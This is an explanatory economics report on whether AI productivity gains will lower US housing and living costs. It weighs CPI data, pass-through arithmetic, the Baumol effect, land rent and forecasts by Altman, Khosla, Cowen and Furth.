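# Whether AI Productivity Gains Lower Housing and Living Costs in the United States

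## What affordability means and how a productivity gain becomes a lower price

Economists disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will make it cheaper to live in the United States. AI systems can write, program, read documents and plan, so a firm that uses them may be able to produce the same goods or services with fewer hours of work. Productivity is output per hour of work, or per unit of labour and capital together, and over the long run its growth is the main reason people can buy more than earlier generations could. But a productivity gain inside a firm does not by itself lower rents or grocery bills. The saving may reach households as lower prices or higher pay, stay with the firm's owners, or raise the price of the land the firm needs. Some writers expect AI to make essentials cheap. Others expect land, zoning and hands-on work to keep the gains from reaching households,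 or think the outcome depends mostly on who owns the scarce assets.

In public debate, affordability roughly means how much of a household's income, or how many hours of its work, a good takes. The government publishes no such statistic. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, objects to the term for that reason in *Is There an Affordability Crisis?* (2026), a podcast interview from February. He says he can tell whether real wages are rising or falling, but affordability is "not some economic measure", and he doubts that any reasonable measure of it would look worse now than ten or twenty years ago. He charitably interprets politicians who use the word as wanting to lower the real cost of particular items, and says they could almost certainly do something about housing and health care.

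### Four meanings of one word

The price level is how high prices are overall, and inflation is the rate at which it rises. Furman put the price level 25 percent above 2019. When inflation returns to 2 percent, prices keep rising slowly from their higher level, so low inflation does not bring back the prices shoppers remember from 2019. Donald Trump promised in the 2024 campaign to bring prices down. Furman answers that individual prices do fall after a spike, as those of eggs and gasoline have, but that overall prices fall only in a massive recession or under a very different policy regime.

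The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, aims for 2 percent inflation. If AI lowered the overall price level, the Fed would probably loosen policy until prices rose again. Even a very large productivity gain would then mostly make pay rise faster than prices, with some goods getting cheaper and others not.

A relative price is the price of one good compared with others, or with wages. *Affordability, fast and slow* (2026), from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, distinguishes a burst of general inflation, which it calls fast affordability, from a slow rise in the relative prices of certain essentials. A home cost about 3.5 times the median household income in the 1990s and about 5 times in 2024. Premiums for family health insurance through an employer have risen 342 percent since 1999, while average hourly earnings have risen 119 percent. Niskanen attributes the slow rise to limits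 on supply and to the Baumol effect, the tendency of services with slow productivity growth to become more expensive because their wages must keep up with wages elsewhere.

The real wage is what an hour's pay will buy. It is the only one of the four that reflects both pay and prices. A good whose price never falls still becomes more affordable if pay grows faster than its price.

People do not distinguish between these, and they have no reason to. Furman thinks the public's "mental CPI" (consumer price index) is something like the largest of all the price increases, so shoppers notice when meat gets more expensive but not when eggs get cheaper. But people worry most about the slow-moving items. In a January 2026 New York Times poll that Niskanen cites, 25 percent of respondents named housing as the cost that worried them most, 15 percent named medical care, and 8 percent named food. Among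 people under 30, 52 percent named housing, compared with 7 percent of those over 65.

### What households spend, and what has happened to prices and pay

The average US household spent $81,905 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual survey, *Consumer Expenditures* (2026). Housing accounted for 33.9 percent of that spending, transportation 16.5 percent, food 13.0 percent, health care 7.9 percent and education 1.9 percent. These percentages are called budget shares.

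"Housing" here includes utilities, furniture and cleaning supplies. Shelter alone comes to $17,626, or 21.5 percent. Groceries are $6,491, a bit under 8 percent, and restaurants make up the rest of food spending. Education's share is small because most households pay no tuition in a given year, but for a family with a child in college it can cost as much as rent. The health figure leaves out employers' contributions to premiums.

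The bureau's *Consumer Price Index* (2019) and *Consumer Price Index* (2026) releases allow a comparison of prices in October 2019 and October 2026. Average hourly pay in the private sector rose about 35 percent over the same seven years, from $28.22 to $38.00, according to the bureau's *Real Earnings* (2019) and *Real Earnings* (2026). The last column of the table divides one change by the other.

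| Category | Weight in the index, Sept. 2026 (%) | Price change, Oct. 2019 to Oct. 2026 (%) | Change in what an hour's average pay buys (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100 | +31 | +3 |
| Shelter | 35.2 | +35 | 0 |
| Groceries | 8.2 | +33 | +1 |
| Medical care services | 6.8 | +20 | +12 |
| Goods other than food and energy | 18.8 | +17 | +15 |

An hour of average pay therefore buys the same amount of shelter as in 2019, barely more groceries, and noticeably more manufactured goods. The medical figure may surprise readers who expect health care always to get more expensive, but seven years with a burst of general inflation in the middle are a poor guide to a decades-long trend. Niskanen's premium figures measure what families pay for insurance, which rises with the amount of care as well as its price.

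Overall, real wages rose only 2.6 percent in seven years, and they have recently fallen. In the year to September 2026, pay grew 3.2 percent and prices 3.7 percent. The bureau has no figure for the year to October because a lapse in government funding stopped it from collecting prices in October 2025. Ben Casselman of The New York Times reported in August that real wages had fallen for four months in a row through July; before the pandemic, he wrote, such declines never lasted more than a month or two. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, also found a decline using a different series, in which private-sector wages and salaries were down 0.4 percent in real terms in the second quarter. It attributed the decline partly to energy prices and the conflict in Iran.

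Whether pay has kept up with inflation depends on the pay measure, price measure and starting date, all of which readers can change in Brookings' *Has pay kept up with inflation?* (2026). Average pay also moves when the mix of jobs shifts, even if no individual worker gets a raise. Averages hide the gap between high and low earners, too. The Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* reports that between 1979 and 2025 real wages grew 1.1 percent a year near the top of the scale and 0.5 percent near the bottom. Furman says that pay has grown faster at the bottom in recent years, so the institute's finding that low-wage growth stalled in 2025 may mark the end of that trend.

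### How the price index measures shelter

Shelter carries more than a third of the weight in the CPI, and most of that weight is an estimate of rent that homeowners don't pay. Brookings' *How does the Consumer Price Index account for the cost of housing?* explains that for tenants, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts rent, including any government subsidy that goes to the landlord. For homeowners, it uses owners' equivalent rent, the amount their home would rent for. Owners' equivalent rent makes up 25.9 percent of the index and tenants' rent 7.7 percent, because there are more owners than renters and their homes would rent for more.

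The bureau describes the procedure in its *CPI rent and owners' equivalent rent (OER) questions and answers*. Survey staff ask owners what their home would rent for each month, unfurnished and without utilities. The answers determine only how heavily owner-occupied housing counts in the index. The month-to-month changes come from actual rents on a sample of rented homes. The bureau splits this sample into six groups and checks the rents in one group each month, about 6,000 homes, so it returns to each home every six months. Detached houses make up only about a quarter of the sample, and their rents do not always move with apartment rents, so the bureau has given them extra weight in the owners' figure since January 2023.

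Before 1983 the bureau treated buying a house like buying any other consumer good. It stopped because that method can give wrong results for things people buy largely as investments, according to an archived fact sheet, *Consumer Price Indexes for Rent and Rental Equivalence*. "You're consuming the services of a house," Steve Reed, an economist at the bureau, told Marketplace in *Owners equivalent rent a key property of inflation* (2022).

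The reasoning is sound for a price index, but it leaves out two numbers that matter a great deal to a first-time buyer, the purchase price and the mortgage rate. Furman cites work by Judd Cramer and Larry Summers suggesting that people experience the mortgage rate as a price. Most American mortgages have a fixed rate, so a rise affects existing owners only when they move or refinance, which can take years. The expenditure survey does reflect some of the effect of higher rates, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics named mortgage rates among the reasons household spending on housing grew in 2024. According to a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta measure quoted by Niskanen, a median-income household would need to spend 43 percent of its income to own the median-priced home, compared with the usual "affordable" ceiling of 30 percent.

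So the flat shelter line in the table can be accurate even if buyers are right that homes have become unaffordable. If AI made construction cheaper, that would lower the CPI only once it lowered rents. A fall in house prices alone would help buyers but leave the index unchanged.

### Following one saving to a household

An imaginary firm charges $200 to prepare a tax return, of which $120 is labour. AI software cuts the staff's time by a quarter, which saves the firm $30 a return.

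If no rival has the software, the firm can still charge $200 and keep the full $30 saving. Once competitors buy the same tool, any of them can charge less than $200 and still make a profit, so the price starts to fall. Suppose it settles at $185. Customers have then received $15 of the $30, and the pass-through, the share of a producer's cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price, is one half. The other $15 may go to the owners, the staff, or the software company as a license fee, or it may fund longer appointments. For a household that buys one tax return a year, $15 is about 0.02 percent of average spending. Even a large price drop does little for affordability when the product is a small share of the household's budget.

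How much of a cost saving firms pass on to buyers depends on the market. Where many firms have the same technology and can expand without their unit costs rising, competition should eventually pass the whole saving to buyers. In the standard textbook case, a monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve passes on half. Pass-through can also take time. Import tariffs raise costs instead of lowering them, and in early 2026 Furman judged that many companies had so far passed on only part of the increase.

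Households can also gain without any price falling. Suppose a basket of goods costs $100 and a worker earns $25 an hour, so the basket takes four hours of work. If AI cuts the price to $95, the basket takes 3.8 hours. It also takes 3.8 hours if the price stays at $100 and the worker's pay rises to $26.32. The worker gains equally either way, but a retiree, or someone whose own pay did not rise, gains only if the price falls. The form of a gain therefore matters as well as its size.

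In the expenditure survey, the lowest-income fifth of households had an average income of $18,125 in 2025 and spent an average of $37,935. Savings, borrowing and unreported help presumably covered the gap. A 1 percent fall in all prices would be worth about 2 percent of income to these households and about 0.6 percent to the top fifth.

### Putting the steps into a formula

The same chain, applied to every category a household buys, gives a rough estimate of how far AI could lower the cost of living:

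**fall in living costs = sum over categories of (budget share × share of the price that AI can affect × saving on that part × pass-through)**

The numbers in this housing example are purely illustrative. Suppose housing takes up 35 percent of a household's budget, close to the weight of shelter in the CPI. Suppose also that AI can affect a tenth of what people pay for housing (design, paperwork, property management, and some site work), that it cuts the cost of that tenth by 30 percent, and that half the saving reaches residents. Living costs then fall by 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.00525, or about 0.5 percent, which is some $430 a year on the average budget.

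A bundle of services such as tax preparation, legal help and insurance administration is a much smaller category, with an illustrative budget share of 0.05. If AI can affect 60 percent of the price, and the saving and pass-through are the same as before, the result is 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.0045. This category is one-seventh the size of housing but produces nearly as large a saving, because a much larger share of its price pays for work that software can do.

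The exposed share also limits how much AI can lower living costs. If AI eliminated the exposed tenth of housing costs and residents received all the savings, living costs would fall by only 3.5 percent. For AI to make housing radically cheaper, it would have to affect far more than a tenth of the price, perhaps with robots, or change what makes up the rest, especially land.

The formula is a first approximation. It holds the household's shopping habits fixed, although people buy more of whatever gets cheaper. It also ignores pay, so a full account would add wage growth to the fall in prices. The bigger weakness is that it treats the four numbers as independent of each other and of cost increases elsewhere. If AI makes some people much richer and they bid for the same houses, higher house prices can turn the housing line negative even while building costs fall.

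In housing, the pass-through depends heavily on the housing supply elasticity, the percentage rise in the number of homes that follows a 1 percent rise in their price. If prices in a city rise 10 percent and builders add 15 percent to the housing stock, the elasticity is 1.5. If builders in another city add only 1 percent after the same price rise, it is 0.1. Suppose AI takes $20,000 off the cost of building an apartment. In the first city, builders add homes until falling rents remove the extra profit, so tenants get most of the $20,000. In the second, the rules allow few new homes whatever they cost to build. Builders competing for the few permitted sites can bid up to $20,000 more per apartment, so the saving goes to the landowners.

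## The case that AI will make essentials cheap

Optimists would dispute the assumption in the housing example above that AI can affect only a tenth of the price. They argue that almost everything people buy consists of labour if you trace it back far enough, so machines that can do the labour can lower almost the whole price. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the best-known version of this argument in 2021. Investors, executives and a few economists have made others since.

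### Moore's law for everything

Moore's law describes a long-running pattern in computing, in which the processing power that a dollar buys has roughly doubled every couple of years. In the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) asked readers to imagine that for decades everything, including housing, education, food and clothing, "became half as expensive every two years". Prices would fall about 29 percent a year, and a $2,000 monthly rent would be about $63 after ten years.

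Altman offered this as something to imagine and gave no date for it, but he did give dates for the technology. He wrote that programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years and do assembly-line work within ten. The first forecast came true on time, and the deadline for the second is 2031.

He also conceded that the costs of housing, health care and higher education had risen significantly, and argued that redistributing wealth would not work if they kept rising steeply. He proposed making the goods themselves cheap. In his example, if robots can build a house on land you already own, using solar power and materials they mine and refine on site, the house costs about as much as renting the robots. If other robots made those robots, the rental is cheap too.

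### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI, has given the most specific numbers. *Famed investor Vinod Khosla predicts free AI labor* (Shontell, 2026) quotes him as expecting AI to be able to do 80 percent of jobs from about 2030. He suspects that by 2040 an income of $30,000, or maybe even $10,000, will buy much more than $100,000 does today. For that to happen, prices would have to fall by at least 70 to 90 percent in 14 years, or roughly 8 to 15 percent a year. He expects education, health care and housing all to become much more affordable. In The Wall Street Journal's *AI Will Drive Broad Deflation, Silicon Valley Pioneer Vinod Khosla Says*, he says the expertise of doctors, engineers and teachers will be "near-free".

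Marc Andreessen, another venture capitalist, talks of "hyper-deflation". He thinks that if AI did replace most workers, things that once cost $100 would sell for a penny, according to *Billionaire investor Marc Andreessen says AI destroying jobs and making everyone poor* (Burleigh, 2025). *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Musk's prediction that by 2036 there will be so many goods and services that money stops mattering.

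Musk told an interviewer that he expects prices to fall because the money supply cannot grow as fast as output will (Fortune, 2025). This is the weakest part of his argument, because the Fed would probably not let the overall price level keep falling. His forecast makes more sense as a claim that incomes will rise much faster than prices. Musk also argued at the White House in September 2026 that AI would increase demand for human labour (Hilotin, 2026). If so, wages would not fall to zero, and households would gain mostly through their pay.

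Altman still makes the general claim. At a town hall in January 2026 he called AI "massively deflationary", as Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Says AI Will Cause Massive Deflation*, recounts. But he is more cautious when someone asks about particular goods. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen took him through them one at a time:

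- **Food:** Altman would bet on lower prices, and would be "very disappointed" if they weren't down in a decade.
- **Health care:** He expects Americans to spend less, because AI will help find cures or cheap treatments for diseases that now need expensive long-term care. Cowen expects them to spend more, since they will live longer and have more treatments to buy.
- **Housing:** It "just looks super hard". Altman doesn't think AI has a direct way to make homes cheaper any time soon.

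OpenAI's plan, set out in June in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), promises affordable AI and a chance for everyone to share in the prosperity it creates. The plan does not forecast housing or food prices.

The economists who share some of this optimism make smaller claims. Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, told Fortune (2026) that so many goods have become cheaper that people don't fully appreciate how much better they live than 20 or 30 years ago. Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at the Wharton School, expects AI to strengthen competition. His argument is more about whether companies pass savings on to customers than about labour becoming free.

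### From free labour to lower prices

The argument starts from the labour used at every stage of production. RethinkX's *Why will all products and services get cheaper, not just some* (2026) notes that people extract the raw materials, make the product, transport it and sell it, and that other people built the machines and buildings they use. A loaf of bread requires work from the baker, the truck driver, the farmer and the tractor maker.

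Khosla puts US labour at $15 trillion of GDP, about half the total. The other half goes mainly to the owners of capital and land, to replacing worn-out equipment, and to taxes. If all labour became free and everything else stayed the same, prices would fall by about half. A fall of 70 or 90 percent would require the other half to shrink as well. Robots that build robots would help by making equipment cheaper, but they would not make land cheaper.

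For AI to make essentials cheap, machines have to do the work, and much of that work is physical. Suppose a house takes $100,000 of labour, of which $20,000 is design, scheduling and paperwork. Software that did all the office work for free would save a fifth of the labour cost, and any further savings would require robots. The case therefore depends heavily on robots arriving soon after the software. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman wrote that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. He pictured people making the first million humanoid robots by conventional means, after which the robots would dig minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more of themselves.

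*GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, models a similar chain mathematically. Investment buys computing power, which automates a growing share of tasks and raises output, and some of that output is reinvested in AI. The model does not distinguish manual from mental work, so it cannot show what happens if robots lag ten years behind software. Users can add a fixed factor such as land, which may slow growth as automation advances. The model is useful for studying how automation raises output but much less so for studying who receives it, because a single planner invests on behalf of a representative consumer. It has no firms that could keep the savings or households that could miss out.

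Competition has to turn lower costs into lower prices. Altman told Cowen that profit margins on most goods and services would go "dramatically down". In *AI may prove disinflationary because agents can negotiate contracts and deals*, Pringle (2026) describes Siegel's argument that personal AI agents would shop and bargain for their users, so a firm that charges too much would lose customers who previously wouldn't have looked for a better deal. Bridgewater (2023), an investment firm, argues that even companies with strong pricing power will often cut prices, because they can earn more by selling more.

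A textbook monopolist passes on only half of any cost saving to customers. If AI cut the unit cost of an $80 product from $60 to zero, the price would fall only to $50.

The law also has to allow machines to do the work, and Andreessen doubts it will. He says a large share of American jobs are licensed, unionised or in the civil service, so AI "literally" cannot replace the people in them. In Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, he worried that doctor licensing and teachers' unions would "basically outlaw" AI health care and education. He means this to reassure people about their jobs, but it undercuts the forecast of cheap services, since rules that stop AI from replacing doctors also shield their fees from competition. He still held this view in June 2026, when he and Girishankar discussed institutions as a bigger barrier than technology in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen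 and Girishankar 2026).

### What happened to food

Farming is the optimists' best precedent, because machines replaced most of the labor in an essential, physical industry and families kept much of the gain. According to Bridgewater, farming employed close to 85 percent of American workers around 1800 and employs about 1.4 percent today. In Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys, food made up about 43 percent of the average family's spending in 1901, about 30 percent in 1950 and 13 percent in 2025.

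Farming also needs land, but land costs did not cancel out the savings from better technology. Better seed and fertiliser raised the harvest from each acre, while machines reduced the hours of work. Builders could similarly put more homes on each acre where land-use rules allow it.

Food is a weaker precedent for how fast prices could fall. Its share of spending has halved roughly once every 70 years, while Altman's essay describes prices halving every two years. The share also fell partly because people got richer, and richer families spend a smaller part of their income on food even if its price does not change. So the fall in the share overstates the fall in the price.

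### Why both sides cite the prices since 2000

Between January 2000 and the middle of 2022, the bureau's consumer price index rose about 75 percent, and the hourly pay of rank-and-file workers roughly doubled. The price of hospital services roughly tripled, college tuition rose by more than 150 percent, and child care prices a little more than doubled. Clothing cost about the same as in 2000, while toy prices fell by around 70 percent and television prices by more than 90 percent. Much of the fall in television prices reflects better quality, because the bureau counts a larger, sharper screen at the same price as a price cut.

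Andreessen attributes these numbers to regulation. In a newsletter quoted by Fortune (2023), he wrote that technology lowers prices and raises quality every year in lightly regulated industries, while innovation in education, health care and housing is "virtually forbidden". He predicted that a wall-sized television would cost $100 and a college degree $1 million. If he is right, AI could make education, health care and housing cheap once regulations allow its use.

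Sceptics attribute the same numbers to the Baumol effect, because factories became more productive and nurseries did not. Andreessen's own firm, a16z, makes this point in an essay on why air conditioners are cheap but repairing them is expensive.

The Baumol effect predicts that a service whose productivity never improves will rise in price about as fast as pay, and child care prices did almost exactly that. Hospital and college prices rose much faster than pay, so something else contributed, possibly regulation.

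Technology can also get around the Baumol effect by changing the product. A string quartet, the standard example of the effect, needs the same four players for the same number of minutes as it did two centuries ago. Concerts are still expensive, but a16z points out that recordings and streaming have made listening to music almost free. Optimists hope that AI tutors and doctors will do the same for teaching and medicine. That is plausible for explaining algebra or reading a scan, but much less so for bathing a patient or minding a two-year-old.

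Recently, even some goods that had been getting cheaper have risen in price. AI data centres have driven up the price of memory chips, and a Stifel analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) in May said that 2026 was the first year in 65 in which the prices of tech goods were rising faster than wages. *AI was sold as a deflation machine* (Neely, 2026) summarises the journalist Derek Thompson's argument that Americans were promised falling prices and have so far got rising ones. An optimist can answer that the data centres have to be built before prices can fall, but that answer is plausible only for a few years.

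### Altman's exception for land

Altman's robots build on "land you already own", so his example leaves out the cost of land, which matters a great deal to anyone who rents. In 2021 he described land as "one of the few truly finite assets" and assumed its value would rise faster as people understood what AI would do. In *Three Observations* (2025) he expected many goods to become dramatically cheaper, while the prices of luxury goods and land might rise "even more dramatically".

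As a remedy, Altman proposed in 2021 an annual tax of 2.5 percent on the value of all privately held land, paid in dollars, and on the value of every company above a certain size, paid in shares. An American Equity Fund would distribute the proceeds to every citizen over 18. Altman credits the idea of taxing land to Henry George, a nineteenth-century political economist who argued that land gains its value from what the community does around it, so the community should share in that value.

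He valued US companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in ten years and that the tax would then cut their value by 15 percent, leaving $136 trillion. A 2.5 percent tax on that amount would raise $3.4 trillion, or about $13,500 for each of 250 million adults.

A 15 percent drop in value looks too small. Suppose a plot brings in $5 a year and investors want a 5 percent return, so it sells for $100. With an annual tax of 2.5 percent of its value, the price has to fall to about $67 before the plot returns 5 percent again. If companies also lost a third of their value, the payment would be about $10,700. That is still a lot of money, and it would go to renters as well as owners.

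Land would still be expensive to live on under the tax. A buyer would pay less up front but then pay the tax every year, which comes to about the same cost over time. The plan would mostly help households through the payments, which they could put toward that cost.

### What would have to happen, by category

If prices halved every two years, the drop would be obvious without statistical analysis. Forecasts of slower declines are harder to check, and the test differs from one good to the next.

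| Category | The forecast | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Tax, legal and other office services | Andreessen: cheap or free | Fees fall first and fastest, since this work needs no robots |
| Groceries | Altman: lower by about 2035 | Prices rise more slowly than pay for years while machines take over picking, packing and trucking |
| Health care | Altman and Khosla: cheaper | Premiums and bills take a smaller share of income even if people use more care, and regulators let AI treat patients |
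| College | Khosla: much more affordable | Tuition falls, or employers accept cheap AI teaching in place of a degree |
| Child care | None of those above | Robots do hands-on care that parents trust, or each worker safely looks after more children |
| Housing | Khosla: much more affordable; Altman: very hard | Rents fall relative to pay in cities where land is expensive, as well as where it is cheap |

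The benefit of lower prices also depends on what happens to incomes. A household whose income drops from $100,000 to $30,000 needs prices to fall by 70 percent to buy as much as before. Khosla expects most of the $15 trillion that Americans earn from work to disappear, and he supports a universal basic income to replace some of it. He agreed with Musk that money might not matter by 2036, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance".

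## The case that scarce land and hands-on services will absorb the gains

The house in Altman's example is cheap because robots do all the work and the buyer already owns the land. Sceptics start from those two conditions. Most accept that AI will make the country richer but doubt that it will noticeably lower what families pay for care, schooling or housing.

People who expect scarce land and hands-on services to absorb the gains give two reasons, which are often confused because both lead to higher prices. One is the Baumol effect, which makes hands-on work more expensive when pay rises elsewhere. The other is scarce land. Where builders can't easily add homes, people with more money bid up the price of existing homes, and the gain goes to their owners. Under the Baumol effect, an average worker can still afford as much care as before, but where land is scarce, that worker may not be able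 to afford as much housing.

### A slow service in a fast economy

Suppose a toy factory and a nursery both pay $20 an hour. A factory worker makes one toy an hour, and a nursery worker looks after one child. A toy and an hour of care each cost $20 in labor.

A new machine then lets each factory worker make two toys an hour. If toys still sell for $20, each worker now brings in $40 an hour, so factories compete for staff until pay reaches about $40. The nursery has to match that or lose its carers. Since one carer still minds one child, it has to charge $40 an hour.

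| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay in both industries | $20 | $40 |
| Price of a toy | $20 | $20 |
| Price of an hour of care | $20 | $40 |
| Hours of work that buy a toy | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hours of work that buy an hour of care | 1 | 1 |

An hour of care used to cost as much as one toy and now costs as much as two, so its relative price has doubled. But an hour of care still takes one hour of work to buy. Someone who works 40 hours could once buy 20 toys and 20 hours of care, and can now buy 20 toys and 30 hours of care.

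Helland and Tabarrok (2019), in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, compare the labour cost of performing a string quartet in 1826 and 2010. Beethoven's No. 14 took about 2.66 hours of labour in both years, but a production worker's hourly wage rose from $1.14 to $26.44 after inflation. The labour cost of one performance therefore rose from about $3 to about $70, a 23-fold increase. They describe the modern quartet as "costlier but not less affordable", because the society that pays for it is also about 23 times as productive.

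That is why they think the higher price is worth paying. They dislike the usual name for this effect, "cost disease". If toys get cheaper relative to care, care must get more expensive relative to toys, and the only way to prevent that is for productivity to rise equally everywhere or not at all. Faster productivity growth in child care would be better still, but growth in toy-making alone lets people have more of both.

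Helland and Tabarrok's evidence is that Americans bought more medical care and schooling as they became more expensive. The number of physicians per person has more than doubled since 1960 while physicians' real incomes tripled, and schools have hired more teachers per pupil as teachers became more expensive. If waste or bad rules had simply raised the cost, people should have bought less. They think this happened with big-city subways, which cost 2 to 10 times as much to build in New York and Los Angeles as in other developed countries.

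They also compared 139 industries from 1987 to 2016. Prices rose most where productivity grew slowest, especially in industries that employ many college graduates. The amount of regulation explained little of the difference, which counts against Andreessen's reading of the price data since 2000. But they measured regulation using the text of federal regulations, which leaves out state licensing of doctors and local zoning, both among the most important rules in medicine and housing.

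Other economists accept the Baumol effect but doubt that it explains so much. Bryan Caplan, in Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High*, argues that government spending on schools and medicine greatly amplified it by raising demand for teachers and nurses, which raised their pay. Kling, in *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*, also points to restrictions on supply, though he concedes that health spending has risen at a similar rate in most developed countries, which counts against any explanation based on one country's policies. Both objections help explain why hospital and college prices have risen faster than pay since 2000, which the Baumol effect can't explain alone.

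Households may pay part of the higher cost of hands-on services through taxes. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models public services as more labour-intensive than market production. When labour becomes expensive relative to machines, each unit of public service costs more in terms of the private goods the country could have made instead. A family could pay less for software but more in taxes for its schools.

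For AI, the weakest step in the argument is that pay rises everywhere. The toy factory wanted more workers. If the machine had replaced its workers instead, they would have looked for jobs at the nursery, and carers' pay might have fallen. Care would then be cheaper, which would help people who live off investments but do little for people who live off wages. Even if average pay does rise, a retiree on a fixed pension has to pay $40 for an hour of care that used to cost $20.

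### Where land takes the gain

The nursery must pay its carers more to keep them, but a building plot in Manhattan would still be there if its owner earned nothing from it. Most of what a tenant pays for the location is therefore economic rent, which is income an owner receives because an asset is scarce, beyond what is needed to keep it in use. According to Fair Observer, Henry George used this reasoning in 1879 to explain why poverty had persisted, and deepened in the most advanced cities, through decades of railways, telegraphs and factories. He argued that output per worker had multiplied and landowners had captured the gains as rent.

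How much they capture depends on how far buyers and builders respond to a higher price:

**price growth = demand growth ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)**

Demand growth is how much more housing people would want if prices stayed the same. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which they cut back when prices rise 1 percent. If demand grows 10 percent and the demand elasticity is 0.7, a gap of 10 percentage points opens between demand and supply. In a city with a supply elasticity of 0.5, each 1 percent rise in price adds 0.5 percent more homes and reduces demand by 0.7 percent, closing 1.2 points of that gap. Prices therefore have to rise about 8.3 percent (10 ÷ 1.2). With a supply elasticity of 3, they rise about 2.7 percent (10 ÷ 3.7).

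Economists dispute how much American cities differ in how easily they can add housing. Joseph Gyourko, writing for Brookings (2026), blames deficient supply for worsening affordability. Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, find that prices rose just as fast with income in cities that standard measures class as easy to build in as in cities classed as hard.

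The formula does not show how the rent increase affects different households. Suppose the extra demand in the first city comes from half the households getting a 20 percent raise while the other half get none, and that people want housing in proportion to their income. A renter without a raise who paid $2,000 a month would now pay about $2,167 for the same apartment, or $2,000 more a year. If that renter cuts back as the elasticity implies, they end up with nearly 6 percent less housing, perhaps by taking a smaller place or a roommate. Households with the raise end up with about 14 percent more. In the second city, the same apartment costs $650 more a year, and the renter without a raise ends up with about 2 percent less housing.

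Land takes only part of the raise for households that got one. If housing is a third of their spending, an 8.3 percent increase in its cost uses up a little under 3 points of the 20 percent raise. An owner without a raise doesn't pay the increase, but can gain from the higher price only by moving somewhere cheaper. The claim that land absorbs the gains is therefore too strong for most people whose income rises with the economy. Renters whose income doesn't rise end up worse off, so for them the claim is if anything too weak.

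*Household Expenditures, Wages, Rents* (Davis and Ortalo-Magné, 2007) presents a stronger version. In its model, identical households spend 24 percent of their income on rent and move freely between metropolitan areas, each of which has a fixed amount of housing. If pay in one area grows 1 percent faster than elsewhere, people move in until rents there have grown about 4.2 percent faster. Since 24 percent of 4.2 is about 1, landlords get the entire local raise. Real landlords seem to get less, because rents in 2000 differed less between high-wage and low-wage areas than the model predicts. Still, the model matters for any forecast that AI will enrich a few cities.

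Rents can rise even if no one gets a raise, provided cheaper goods leave people with money to spare. Suppose a household spends $1,000 a month on things AI can make, and their price halves. If it buys the same amount, it has $500 a month left to bid for a better location, but if it buys twice as much, it has nothing left over and rents need not change. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models whether productivity in one sector frees up money to compete for goods in fixed supply. The model also counts each person's holdings of the fixed asset as part of their wealth, so owners grow richer as its price rises.

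According to the Kenan Institute's *Balancing Growth and Inflation in an AI-Fueled Economy* (2026), households and businesses that expect a productivity boom can start spending more before the gains arrive, which pushes up prices in general. However, the institute thinks business investment is the bigger inflation risk, and it finds the link from land and construction costs to housing inflation unclear.

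### Cowen's household budget

Cowen tested both arguments in *A household expenditure approach to measuring AI progress* (July 2025), asking what AI would do over the next five years to the main items an ordinary American household buys. He is optimistic about the technology but expects living costs to fall only a little and perhaps to rise.

Rent is Tyler Cowen's firmest example. The limits on housing are mostly on supply, and AI does not remove them. AI could also make living near other talented people more profitable, which would raise rents where they gather, though their pay would rise too. In a talk at Google DeepMind, transcribed in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on AI* (2025), he named the Bay Area and London as likely places for this and said that nothing in AI would lower your rent, "no matter how good it is in the tests".

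On food, he disagrees with Altman mainly about timing. He thinks AI could lower prices through better crops, irrigation and weather forecasts, but in twenty years rather than Altman's ten. New farming methods spread slowly, and much of rural Mexico still farms without tractors. In the short run, AI's demand for energy could make food more expensive.

He thinks AI already helps motivated people learn more for less money. But the early school grades are no cheaper, and students will have to keep paying for credentials for the foreseeable future. He is also unsure when AI will help people who don't much want to learn.

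His method is weakest on health care. As he told Altman, he expects longer lives and larger bills, and he says they will be worth it by far. But a household that spends more because it can buy ten more years of life has not faced a price increase in the ordinary sense. If each treatment gets cheaper and people choose to have more of them, total spending is a poor measure of affordability. His forecast is better read as a warning about budgets, since a family that has to pay higher premiums may not feel it chose to spend more.

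### Furth on why richer people mean dearer homes

Salim Furth, an economist who studies cities, made a more detailed argument about housing in *Hopefully, AI will create a perpetual housing crisis* (December 2023). He assumes that AI greatly raises productivity in many kinds of work without changing much in the physical world. He expects construction to lag, especially of low-rise homes, because it depends on individual workers who solve physical problems one site at a time, and he thinks plumbers will be among the last workers AI replaces. He also argues that better software does little to help grow lumber or make cement. He predicts that some people who lose office jobs will move into building, which will help a bit.

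He adds that anyone who argues AI will have a big effect on construction has to accept even bigger effects in most other fields. Homes could therefore become cheaper to build but more expensive relative to everything else. Past building costs fit the Baumol effect only loosely. Helland and Tabarrok estimate that residential construction costs have risen around 40 percent since 1950, while the price of schooling has risen more than fivefold.

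The rest of Furth's argument is that people with higher pay, smaller college loans and lower medical bills will spend the difference on housing, raising the share of income that goes to it. The size of this effect depends on the income elasticity of housing demand, the percentage by which the housing people want rises when their income rises 1 percent. Furth cites three figures, 1.0, two thirds and 0.81, but they don't all measure the same thing.

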